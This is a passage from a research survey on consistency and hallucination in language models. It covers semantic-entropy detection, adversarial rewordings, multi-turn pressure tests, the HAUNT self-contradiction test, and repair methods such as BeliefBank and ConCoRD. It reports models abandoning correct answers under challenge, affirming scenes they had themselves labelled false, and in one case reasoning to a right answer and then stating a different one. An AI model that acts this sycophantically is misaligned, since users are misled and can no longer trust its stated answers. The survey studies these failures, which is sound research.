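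Results on two benchmarks of true-or-false statements are closer to plain contradiction, because a changed verdict means the model called the same statement both true and false. On True-False, Llama3-8B-Instruct changed its verdict on 12.8% of the statements across 50 different sets of worked examples in the prompt. GPT-J-6B changed its verdict on all of them and was right about half the time. On FEVER, a benchmark of claims checked against Wikipedia, Bloom-7.1B was also right half the time but changed its verdict on only 0.6% of the claims. Ambiguity alone would rank it as the most reliable model in the study, although it most likely gave nearly every claim the same verdict.

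### Detecting hallucinations by disagreement

If guesses vary, a system can look for them by asking the model again. SelfCheckGPT, introduced by Manakul, Liusie and Gales in 2023, generates several more responses to the same prompt and checks whether they support the first one. Kuhn and colleagues proposed a related measure, semantic entropy, in the same year, and Farquhar and colleagues applied it to hallucinations in 2024. In a simple form, with ten samples, it works like this:

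1. The system asks the model the same question ten times at a temperature above 0.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "3 July" and "He was born on July 3" form one group. A second, smaller language model usually makes this judgment.
3. It calculates each group's share of the answers, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on.
4. It computes the entropy *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ and flags the answer if *H* is above a chosen threshold.

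If the ten answers form groups of five, three and two, the entropy is

*H* = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum entropy, ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, and ten identical ones would give 0. Without grouping by meaning, ten phrasings of the same date would count as ten different answers.

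If ten answers to a question split into groups of five, three and two, and the groups contradict one another, at most one group can be right, so at least five of the answers are false. However, ten identical wrong answers get the same perfect consistency score as ten identical right ones.

Papers in this field use the word "confabulation" in conflicting ways. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, which proposes a newer variant of the method, uses it for arbitrary answers that disagree across repeated samples. In the classification described earlier, Kim and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that stays the same however the prompt is reworded.

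### Do the detectors find errors or only instability?

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detection methods pick up consistency rather than correctness. They calculated four kinds of detection score for all 16 models on three benchmarks. For each model, they compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, then those of stable and unstable answers. They used a statistical test to check whether the differences were systematic across the models.

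Stability made a significant difference to the scores at the 5% level in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and benchmark, and correctness did in 6. The scores are thus more closely tied to stability, but they are sometimes related to correctness too. Because the test compares only averages, it provides little evidence of how useful a method would be on individual answers.

The study also did not test repeated sampling. Its "SelfCheck" score is based on the idea of SelfCheckGPT, but it uses a single follow-up question that has the model say whether its answer is correct. The other three scores are computed from the probabilities and activations for a single prompt.

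More direct evidence comes from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's greedy answer to a question, drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and sorted the wrong answers into two groups. An error counted as repeated if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as varying otherwise. They then measured how well several methods separated each kind of error from right answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

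| Method | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own judgment, P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on another dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same, combined with a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on varying errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated ones. The low scores on repeated errors follow almost from the definition, since these errors were selected because the samples agreed, which puts their entropy close to zero. A score can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers have varying samples and therefore higher entropy than the errors.

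The drop in the other methods is more informative because their definitions don't require it. Even a probe on the model's activations had more trouble with repeated errors, apparently because the model represents them more like facts than it does other errors.

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, but repeated errors did not, and sometimes became slightly more frequent. Looking for disagreement among a model's answers therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models. Asking a different model may help. Llama-3.1-70B repeatedly made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, and probes on a second model improved detection (last row of the table).

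This study never changed the wording of a question, and some of the repeated errors would probably have changed after a paraphrase. A system that samples several answers and also rewords the question could catch those errors, but no method based on agreement would catch the errors that stay the same.

### A check on more recent models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran a simpler test on stronger models, which they report in the 2026 version of their paper. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system kept the first answer if they were and abstained if they weren't. The paper reports accuracy and a score that deducts one point for each wrong answer, so the difference between the two gives the share of wrong answers to within about a percentage point.

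| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For the first three models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers, so most of their hallucinations on these questions were accompanied by inconsistency. It also removed between 14% and 27% of the right answers. Every model's ordinary accuracy is lower with the check, which is another example of the incentive problem.

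The check removed only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers. Even without the check, the model gave no answer to about a third of the questions, compared with at most 7% for the other models. It may already have declined many of the questions on which its answers would have varied, leaving mostly errors that it repeated.

Two samples give only a rough test of consistency. If a model chooses among three wrong answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two samples will agree 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. Some of the wrong answers that passed the check were therefore guesses that happened to match, and more samples would have exposed the inconsistency. The model also judged whether its own answers were consistent, and the paper does not separate errors in those judgments from errors in the answers.

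### Retrieval can correct answers and make them less stable

Unlike checking answers against each other, retrieval adds new information by searching a collection of documents and putting what it finds into the prompt. It should help with both kinds of error, because a document can supply a missing fact or correct a false one. But Kalai and colleagues point out that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

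Ganesh and colleagues added retrieval from Wikipedia to their 16 models and tested them on Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER, with ten automatic paraphrases of each prompt. Retrieval made many more answers persistently right, but among the remaining errors, more changed from persistent to prompt-sensitive than the reverse. They attribute this change to the search, which often returned different documents for different paraphrases. The figures below are the share of questions for which the documents differed, for Llama3-8B-Instruct with retrieval.

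| Benchmark | Persistently right answers | Persistent errors | Prompt-sensitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-FACTOR | 27% | 45% | 73% |
| FEVER | 88% | 90% | 93% |

The pattern is clear on Wiki-FACTOR but not on FEVER, where the search was so unstable that nearly every question brought up different documents, whether or not the model's answer changed. The choice of documents therefore explains little on FEVER. The Wiki-FACTOR figures show only a correlation. A prompt with little context is hard both to search for and to answer, and the study did not hold the documents fixed to separate the two. Its search method, BM25, matches words, which makes it especially sensitive to paraphrase. The researchers also did not check whether the paraphrases kept their meaning.

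Retrieval can lower a model's consistency by correcting only some of its answers. In one Wiki-FACTOR case without retrieval, Llama3-8B-Instruct mostly completed a passage about a bar owner called Tarracino with the false claim that he retired in 1992, and its self-consistency was 0.82. With retrieval, some paraphrases led to a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model then gave the right answer. The other paraphrases did not find the document and the model still answered 1992, so its self-consistency fell to 0.45.

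## Can rewording or pressure make a model give false answers?

Rewording and pressure can both make a model give false answers, at least in the models researchers have tested. When researchers search through rewordings with the same meaning, they often find one that turns a right answer into a wrong one, and many models give up a right answer when a user disputes it. But the tests also count as hallucinations some unnecessary refusals and some true answers that contradict a false source.

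### Worst-case tests

An adversarial test looks for the worst case among the permitted rewordings of a question. If *A*(*q*) is the set of questions with the same meaning as *q*, *c* is the text supplied with the question, and *H* is a score for how badly the answer departs from that text, the tester looks for

*q*\* = the *q*′ in *A*(*q*) with the highest *H*(*q*′, *c*)

In most recent versions, one language model generates rewordings, the program keeps those that bring the target model closest to giving a wrong answer, and another model discards any that change the meaning.

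The measured failure rate depends on how many rewordings are tried. If a model fails on each rewording independently with probability *p*, the chance that it fails on at least one of *k* rewordings is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 5%, that is 23% for five rewordings and 79% for thirty, although someone who asks once still gets a right answer 95% of the time. *Hallucination-R1* reports this kind of gap, with stronger models generally making fewer errors on a single rewording but still failing noticeably often on the worst of five.

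### Rewording a question about a fixed text

Ganesh and colleagues' retrieval tests could not separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the documents. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) solved this problem in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* by giving the model the same text each time and rewording only the question. They also used greedy decoding, which largely rules out random sampling as an explanation for differences between answers.

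A rewording counted only if a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, decided that the original and reworded questions entailed each other. "Entailed" is used loosely, since questions are neither true nor false. The judge checked that both questions had the same correct answer and that the rewording neither added nor left out anything important. The same model also decided whether each answer was faithful to the text.

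The researchers tested five small open models and five commercial ones on three datasets. FailSafeQA contains questions about long financial documents, ANAH-v2 contains questions about short passages on many subjects, and the part of FaithEval they used contains deliberately false passages. The table shows the share of the commercial models' answers that were faithful before and after the more successful of two searches.

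| Model | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% → 84% | 100% → 86% | 86% → 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98% → 72% | 100% → 78% | 84% → 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94% → 72% | 100% → 76% | 72% → 22% |
| GPT-5-chat | 96% → 82% | 100% → 90% | 92% → 38% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 98% → 46% | 100% → 60% | 82% → 36% |

The paper gives the sample as 100 examples per dataset, but every accuracy for the commercial models is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 were used. The margin of error would then be up to 14 percentage points, much smaller than GPT-5-mini's 50-point drop on FaithEval but too large for ranking the models. Sharma and colleagues found no general link between model size and the success of the searches. They describe their models as smaller and non-reasoning, and leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

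The largest drops are on FaithEval, where a faithful answer repeats a falsehood. One passage argues that devil facial tumour disease, a cancer that Tasmanian devils pass on by biting, is not infectious. MiniMax-M2.1 first gave the passage's answer. After a rewording, it called the disease a transmissible cancer, which is true but counts as a hallucination in this test. This is still a failure for a system that must stick to its documents, but the FaithEval figures don't show how often rewording makes a model give false answers about the world.

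Many of the other failures were refusals. A classifier gave each failure any of five labels that applied:

| Label | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or claimed to lack information | 33% to 56% | 23% |
| Unsupported or invented content | 6% to 9% | 11% to 20% |
| Misread the text | 18% to 22% | 11% to 16% |
| Drew an invalid inference | 18% to 30% | 29% to 36% |
| Did not do what the question asked | 8% to 27% | 8% to 13% |

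The high refusal rate for the open models comes partly from the method, because several searches targeted the phrase "Unable to answer". Invented content, which is what most people mean by hallucination, was the least common failure or close to it in most searches. For the search in the first table, the five shares add up to only 81%, so at least 19% of the failures received no label.

Some of the rewordings also changed the question's meaning. One question asked for the "initial suspected cause" of an earthquake in South Korea, and the text names a fault that experts first suspected and later ruled out. The rewording asked for the "leading theory", which could mean the later explanation. MiniMax-M2.1 answered the first version correctly and declined to answer the second, and the test counted the second response as a failure.

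To check the judge, two people assessed 150 random examples. They showed moderate to substantial agreement with it on whether two questions were equivalent (Cohen's kappa of 0.68 and 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The reported precision implies that one annotator rejected about 18% of the rewordings the judge had accepted, and the other about 11%. The error rate could be higher among the successful attacks, because trying many rewordings gives a program many chances to find one that the judge wrongly accepts. These errors could explain part of the drop, but are unlikely to explain most of it.

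### Rewording questions that come without a text

An earlier study, *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), reworded multiple-choice questions that had no source text. For example, "What is the value of *p* in 24 = 2*p*?" became "If doubling the value of *p* results in 24, what is *p*?" The study selected 347 questions on which all the target models gave the right option the highest probability. An attack succeeded if, in at least one of 30 tries, the model chose a wrong option and gave a false or unfaithful explanation.

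| Model | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64% | 81% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10% | 37% |

The first column shows that repeating questions in their original wording was enough to make Llama-3-3B fail at least once on almost half of them. If every question carried the same risk, its error rate per try would be about 2.2% for the original wording and 5.3% for the reworded one, compared with 0.4% and 1.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B. If the risk varies between questions, the average error rates must be higher than these. The rewordings therefore raised the error rate substantially, but an 80% success rate doesn't mean that the model usually got the reworded questions wrong.

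Liang and colleagues report that none of their rewordings changed the meaning, but they judged this with the same model that had filtered the rewordings. In a separate check of pairs that the model had accepted as equivalent, one person rejected 23% and another rejected 32%. Some of the successful rewordings therefore probably changed the question's meaning.

### Pressure over several turns

A user can also dispute the answer without rewording the question. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model's first answer was right, they followed with up to eight challenges in random order, none of which contained new evidence. Some only expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), some appealed to emotion, expertise or popular opinion, and two proposed a particular wrong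 answer.

The researchers analysed 36,951 turns with methods that medical statisticians use to study survival. The hazard *h*(*t*) is the probability that a model gives its first wrong answer at turn *t*, provided that it has been right until then. The probability that it is still right after turn *t* is

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × ... × (1 − *h*(*t*))

In the test set, 88 of 140 conversations failed within eight turns, which is consistent with a constant chance of about 12% of failing at each turn, given no earlier failure. This failure rate may not be representative of all nine models, because the test set is described as a fifth of the conversations but seems too small. The 36,951 turns imply at least 4,000 conversations, and a fifth of those would be over 800.

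The study's main finding is that the risk of an error rises sharply when a user's message differs greatly in meaning from the one before. However, all the messages came from eight templates, so this difference may largely reflect which template followed which. The paper also concludes that a large total change in meaning over a conversation protects the model. This is doubtful because the total grows with every turn, so conversations that last longer without an error tend to have larger totals. Elsewhere, the paper puts the conversations with the largest totals in its high-risk group, which failed much earlier than the low-risk group.

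The same researchers then gave the eight challenges to nine newer reasoning models (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026, *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*). The paper reports the number of conversations in which each model stayed right throughout, and the last column is calculated from these counts.

| Model | First answer right | Right answers that the model later changed at least once |
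|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 5.7% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 13.2% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 14.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 91.4% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 40.4% |
| Claude-4.5 | 94.9% | 52.3% |

Eight of the nine models were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o on a score that gives early turns more weight. The exception was Claude-4.5, which had the best first answers but changed them most often. In half of the conversations where it changed a right answer, it was wrong for at least two turns and then returned to the right one. The models ran at their default sampling settings, and no turn repeated the question without a challenge, so an unknown share of the changes may be due to chance.

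Li and colleagues attribute half of the failures to "self-doubt" and "social conformity". But these labels mostly describe the challenge that came before each failure, not anything observed in the model. Self-doubt also covers two challenges and social conformity three, while "suggestion hijacking" covers only one. The average number of failures per challenge is 169 for self-doubt, 112 for social conformity and 155 for suggestion hijacking, so the ranking of the categories mostly reflects how the researchers grouped the challenges.

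Changing an answer under pressure can also correct a mistake. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) measured both effects in models that judged whether statements were truthful or deceptive. False pressure lowered every model's accuracy, by 6.3 points on average. Models changed right answers to wrong ones about three times as often as the reverse. That ratio alone is weak evidence of deference, since a model that is right 75% of the time and reverses its answers at random would produce it too. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because a general loss of ability should have lowered accuracy on both kinds of statement. OpenAI's o3 fell from 73% to 55% accuracy on deceptive statements, while accuracy on truthful statements stayed stable or rose slightly across the models.

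### Agreeing with falsehoods that the model had identified

Tests of pressure usually need an answer key. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, designed a test without one, called HAUNT, in which a model is compared with itself:

1. The model writes two true and two false statements about the plot of a film or novel.
2. It then receives the four statements without their labels and marks each as true or false, or answers "I don't know".
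3. In a new conversation, a user describes the two false statements as favorite scenes.

A model contradicts itself if it marks a statement as false in the second step but accepts in the third that the scene exists. Dutta and colleagues tested five models on 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels. They also ran a simpler test in which a user asked about a film's "scene with the Hitler reference" and, in a second message, insisted that there was one. They estimate that about 12% of the films do contain such a reference.

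| Model | Right about its own statements | Accepts its own falsehoods | Confirms a Hitler reference after one or two messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | Very rarely | 9.2% |
| Grok-4 | 97.1% | 11.2% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% | 77.3% |

All the figures are for films, and the first column leaves out "I don't know" answers. The results for novels were similar.

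Lack of knowledge cannot explain most of DeepSeek's failures. Half of the model's own statements were meant to be false, and it mislabelled 8.3% of the full set. It therefore mislabelled at most about 17% of the false statements, yet it accepted 65% of them when a user called them favorite scenes. In one reply, it praised a prisoner's failed escape in *The Shawshank Redemption*, a scene it had made up.

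GPT-5 usually rejected a specific false scene but often accepted a vague suggestion. A specific scene can conflict with what the model has stored about the plot, for example by showing the recapture of a character who gets away. A passing reference to Hitler conflicts with very little, so the model has to guess whether it occurred. The second test may therefore measure guessing as much as deference.

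HAUNT has no independent record of the plots, so a model could write a "false" statement that is actually true and be correct to agree with it later. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It makes the individual rates uncertain, but it is unlikely to explain differences as large as those between Gemini and Claude.

The ranking of models also changes with the kind of pressure. Claude Opus 4 was the most resistant model in HAUNT, whereas Claude-4.5 changed its answers most often under the eight challenges. The two versions may have been trained differently, but the tasks also differ. HAUNT tests whether a model corrects a friendly user's false memory, while the challenges test whether it defends its own answer against repeated criticism.

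### One cause or several?

If unfamiliar wording caused these failures by weakening the internal signal of truth, as Haller and colleagues propose for garbled text, strange rewordings should succeed more often than natural ones. Sharma and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B on FaithEval show no such pattern:

| Change to the question | Average perplexity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single words replaced, using the model's internals | 57 | 24% |
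| Synonyms substituted | 46 | 11% |
| Question rewritten, guided by a judge of the answers | 23 | 32% |
| Question rewritten, guided by the model's probabilities | 50 | 61% |
| Question unchanged, up to three tokens added at the end | 20 | 64% |

Three of the methods had similar perplexities (46 to 57), but their success rates ranged from 11% to 61%. In an extreme case, with Gemma-3-1B on ANAH-v2, word replacement had an average perplexity of 13,379 and succeeded 5% of the time, while one of the rewriting methods had a perplexity of 278 and succeeded 19% of the time.

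The comparison is uneven because the two methods that changed single words had to stay extremely close to the original question. When Sharma and colleagues relaxed this limit for word replacement, nearly every attempt changed the answer, but the judge rejected most of the rewordings for changing the question's meaning. The most successful method adds a meaningless fragment to the question, so it isn't a natural rewording either. Its perplexity is low because the rest of the question is unchanged.

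SECA provides better evidence because its rewordings were complete, fluent questions. On average, they exceeded a GPT-2 perplexity of 60 by 0.3 to 1.1, compared with 1.1 for the original questions. By this measure they were no stranger than the originals, yet they caused more errors. They were usually longer and used more varied vocabulary, which may have made the questions harder to work out. Unfamiliarity can still contribute to failures on garbled text, but it doesn't predict which fluent rewordings will cause errors.

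Direct comparisons of the two kinds of robustness, resistance to attack and performance on unfamiliar data, also fail to show a common cause. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats the two as separate though overlapping abilities. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) found no clear correlation between them in LLaMA2-7b, a negative one in LLaMA2-13b and a positive one in Mixtral. Methods designed to improve one kind gave only limited help with the other. A single cause should have produced a more regular pattern, though these models are old.

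The failures seem to come from a mixture of lost knowledge, misreading and deference. Lost knowledge may explain the failures in SECA, where the model has to supply the facts itself, but SECA's rewordings had less effect in several subjects that depend on recall, such as law and philosophy, than in subjects that depend on reasoning.

It cannot be the main explanation for Sharma and colleagues' results, because the answer is in the text. A passage in ANAH-v2 describes a German granary that also changed the technology of concrete silos. Gemma-3-1B correctly answered that the building was a granary when asked for its "original purpose". But when asked for the "initial intent behind the creation" of the building, it picked the wrong detail from the passage and answered that the aim was to transform silo construction.

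The clearest evidence for deference comes from models that write out their reasoning. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged Qwen3-32B over eight turns and looked at the first turn on which a right answer became wrong. In 51% of these cases, the model still reached the right answer in its written reasoning. In one example, the user asked only "Are you sure?", and the model concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C but then answered D.

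When Li and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning mode, the share of failures in which right reasoning was followed by a wrong answer fell to 13%. They conclude that reasoning creates this mismatch. However, the overall rates suggest that reasoning had a larger effect on other failures. With reasoning, the model gave up a right answer in 12.0% of conversations, and the mismatch occurred in about 6%. Without reasoning, the figures were 30.1% and about 4%. Reasoning therefore made the mismatch only slightly more common, but it cut other failures from about 26% of conversations to 6%, so the mismatch made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

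Some of these mismatches may not be deference. Across these cases, the model gave the right letter an average probability of 0.82 immediately after its reasoning, so if the system sampled its answers, some of the wrong letters may have been chosen by chance. Instructions can also produce false answers without any loss of knowledge. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, a study of tampered questions, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) were most successful at inducing false answers when they added an instruction to answer wrongly, which is better described as the model following instructions than as a failure of memory.

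*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models defer on factual questions through the same process by which they take in any information from the prompt, but give the user's opinion too much weight. This would link deference to errors about a source. It also fits the fact that two of the tests reward opposite behavior. A model does well on FaithEval if it trusts a false passage over its own knowledge, and on HAUNT if it trusts its own knowledge over a false remark. A model that simply believed whatever was in its prompt would do very well on FaithEval and fail HAUNT. To pass both, it has to treat a document differently from a user's recollection.

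Studies of internal representations suggest that deference has more than one form. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined three kinds across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the model's text identified the kind with 58% accuracy, while a linear probe on the activations separated all three perfectly from layer 14 onward. The three kinds were also strongest in response to different inputs, so the probe may partly have detected the type of situation. The result also may not hold for every model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared deference about facts with deference about opinions and found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represents the two more separately than Gemma-3-12B does.

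## What makes models more consistent?

Researchers have made models more consistent by revising conflicting answers after the model gives them, by putting earlier answers into the prompt, and by training models on linked questions. All these methods reduce contradictions, but none eliminates them. Accuracy usually rises less than consistency does, and it rises most when the method also brings in correct rules or answers from outside the model.

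### Changing answers afterwards

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, built a system that stores a model's answers and revises them. The model was Macaw, the source of the inconsistent magpie answers. The system works in batches:

1. It asks Macaw yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and stores each answer with Macaw's confidence in it.
2. It compares the stored answers with 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish".
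3. A solver looks for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. Breaking a rule adds a penalty, and so does reversing one of Macaw's answers, especially a confident one.

For example, Macaw answered that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate, which the rules forbid. Reversing "a pine is a plant" would have broken other rules, because Macaw had also answered that a pine is a tree. The solver therefore reversed "a pine is a vertebrate".

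The system can also include stored answers in the prompt for a new question. The table shows the results after the system has answered all the questions. F1 is an accuracy score that combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true statements that get a "yes". Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the answers obey.

| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3% | 72.5% |
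| Random earlier answers about the same animal or plant in the prompt | 77.8% | 72.3% |
| Relevant earlier answers in the prompt | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Solver | 85.8% | 96.0% |
| Solver and relevant earlier answers | 86.6% | 97.0% |

The large gain in F1 does not show that consistency alone makes answers more accurate. Kassner and colleagues labelled some of the facts by hand and derived the other labels from the same rules the solver enforced, so making the answers obey those rules also moved them toward the answer key. The method also suited Macaw's tendency to say "yes" too often. The model said "yes" to about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of its "yes" answers were right, so rules that let one "yes" exclude another mostly removed false ones.

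*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaces the ready-made rules with an entailment model, which predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The method, ConCoRD, turns each answer into a statement and uses the entailment model to compare the statements in pairs. A solver then chooses the final answers by weighing these relations against the original model's confidence. In the paper's example, a model's most likely answer is "Tbilisi" for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia. The entailment model classifies the two answers as contradictory, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to the model's second choice, "Kabul".

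On questions from BeliefBank, ConCoRD raised the F1 of Macaw-Large from 83.1% to 91.4% and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. When Mitchell and colleagues gave the solver BeliefBank's own rules instead, consistency was 93.4% but F1 was only 86.2%. The answers were therefore more consistent but less accurate, although this did not happen with a larger version of Macaw. The entailment model may also contribute its own knowledge. To judge that "a sparrow is a bird" implies "a sparrow has feet", it must have learned that birds have feet.

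Checking every pair requires many checks, since 20 statements form 380 ordered pairs. It also misses conflicts like the one in Macaw's magpie answers, where any two of the three are compatible but all three together are not. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026) shows that pairwise checks cannot certify a whole set as consistent, and that the number of checks needed to do so grows exponentially in the worst case. Twenty statements have more than a million subsets. The paper proposes repeatedly dividing the set to find the smallest groups that conflict.

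### Results on newer models

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tests Consistency-Guided Decoding, which uses an entailment check to find contradictions between answers to linked questions and then repairs them. Across 17 models, the method raised consistency on whole sets of questions by an average of 6.6 percentage points, and accuracy on single questions by 2.8. GPT-4o's consistency rose by 19.7 points. The best model was consistent on 46.7% of sets before the repair, so the average model must still have failed on nearly half of the sets afterward, if not more.

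The two average gains may largely be the same improvement, since the method could make more sets consistent mostly by correcting a few individual answers. If a set counts as consistent only when all its answers are right, and errors are independent, raising accuracy from 83.0% to 85.8% would raise the share of consistent sets from 48.7% to 55.4%, a gain of 6.7 points. For a model that started at 70% accuracy, the same rise in accuracy would add about 4 points.

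A related method uses only a statement and its negation. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether some premises make a statement true, make it false or leave it unknown, then ask the same about its negation. If one answer is "true" and the other "false", the system accepts them. If either is "unknown", it prompts the model to look again, and if both remain unknown, it uses a yes-or-no question for each. If the model gives the same definite answer for both the statement and its negation, the system prompts it to choose between them.

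| Model | Accuracy, one call | Accuracy with the method | Average calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.7% | 68.1% | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.2% | 49.0% | 4.9 |

The test used 204 problems written in formal logic, and the models did not write out their reasoning. Claude answered "unknown" to 75.5% of the questions on the first call, so much of its gain may come from being told to look again. The method also raised the number of undecidable statements that Claude wrongly called true or false from 13 to 21. Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with asking the original question four or five times, so the benefit of using the negation is still unclear.

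Agreement can also rise without much change in accuracy. In the case-file experiment by Salla and colleagues, the solver repaired most of the inconsistent sets, while accuracy on individual questions stayed about the same.

### How a repair can make a right answer wrong

In ConCoRD, the cost of reversing an answer depends on the odds the model gives it. If the model gives "yes" a probability *p*, the cost is the size of the log-odds:

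cost = |ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))|

Suppose a model had these confidences about magpies:

| Statement | Probability of "yes" | Answer | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A magpie is a bird | 0.9 | Yes | 2.20 |
| Every bird has wings | 0.8 | Yes | 1.39 |
| A magpie has wings | 0.4 | No | 0.41 |

The three answers cannot all be true. If the probabilities are independent, the most probable way to make the answers consistent is to change the last one to "yes", which is also correct. The resulting set has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288, compared with 0.108 for rejecting the second statement instead and 0.048 for rejecting the first. ConCoRD handles only relations between two statements, so this example adds a rule that covers all three.

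Now suppose the model is 95% confident that a whale is a fish and 90% confident that every fish has gills, but only 30% confident that a whale has gills, so it correctly answers "no" to the last question. The penalties for reversing the three answers are 2.94, 2.20 and 0.85, so the solver changes the last one to "yes". This raises the number of false answers from one to two.

By the theorem about uncertain premises, someone who is 95% and 90% sure of the premises must be at least 85% sure of the conclusion, so at least one of the three probabilities has to change in this case. But we can't determine which one is wrong from either the theorem or the solver.

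Something similar happened in BeliefBank, where Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but also that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules linking those features to cats together outweighed a strong rule against the change, so the solver recorded that a rat is a cat. Such a repair improves accuracy only if false answers tend to have lower confidence, or less support from other answers, than the true ones they conflict with.

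### Showing a model its earlier answers

A system can try to prevent a contradiction by including earlier answers in the next prompt. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* tests a version of this method that restates the premises when asking about a conclusion, as well as repeated sampling. These repairs roughly halved the rate of violations in the best models, and GPT-4's rate fell from 18.7% to 9.1%.

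The recap changes what the test measures. In the original test, the model answers each question in a separate conversation, so any agreement has to come from its weights. With a recap, the last prompt contains the premises, so even a model that had never learned anything about magpies could work out that they have wings. The lower rate therefore shows that GPT-4 often draws the right inference from premises in the prompt, but it is weaker evidence that the model's stored information is consistent. The paper acknowledges that the recap makes the queries less independent.

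This may not matter to someone who only needs the answers to agree. A recap also needs no extra model call, whereas repeated sampling multiplies the number of calls. But the system has to store the earlier answers and find the relevant ones, and it may repeat an early mistake. When Kassner and colleagues included Macaw's false answer "a poodle is not a mammal" in the prompt, Macaw stopped classifying a poodle as a dog, which was consistent with the earlier answer but wrong.

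Reminding a model of its earlier answers can also improve accuracy without improving consistency. In BeliefBank, randomly chosen earlier answers about the same animal or plant raised F1 by 8.5 points but left consistency almost unchanged. Kassner and colleagues suggest that such reminders may clear up ambiguity. For example, "a swallow has wings" shows that the question is about the bird. Randomly chosen answers about other animals and plants made no significant difference.

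*LogicVault* combines a memory with a solver. It translates each new answer into formal logic and checks it against all the model's previous answers. If they conflict, it sends the smallest conflicting group of statements back to the model to revise. The model can then correct an old answer instead of making the new one fit, though the model still decides which to change.

### Training on consistent comparisons

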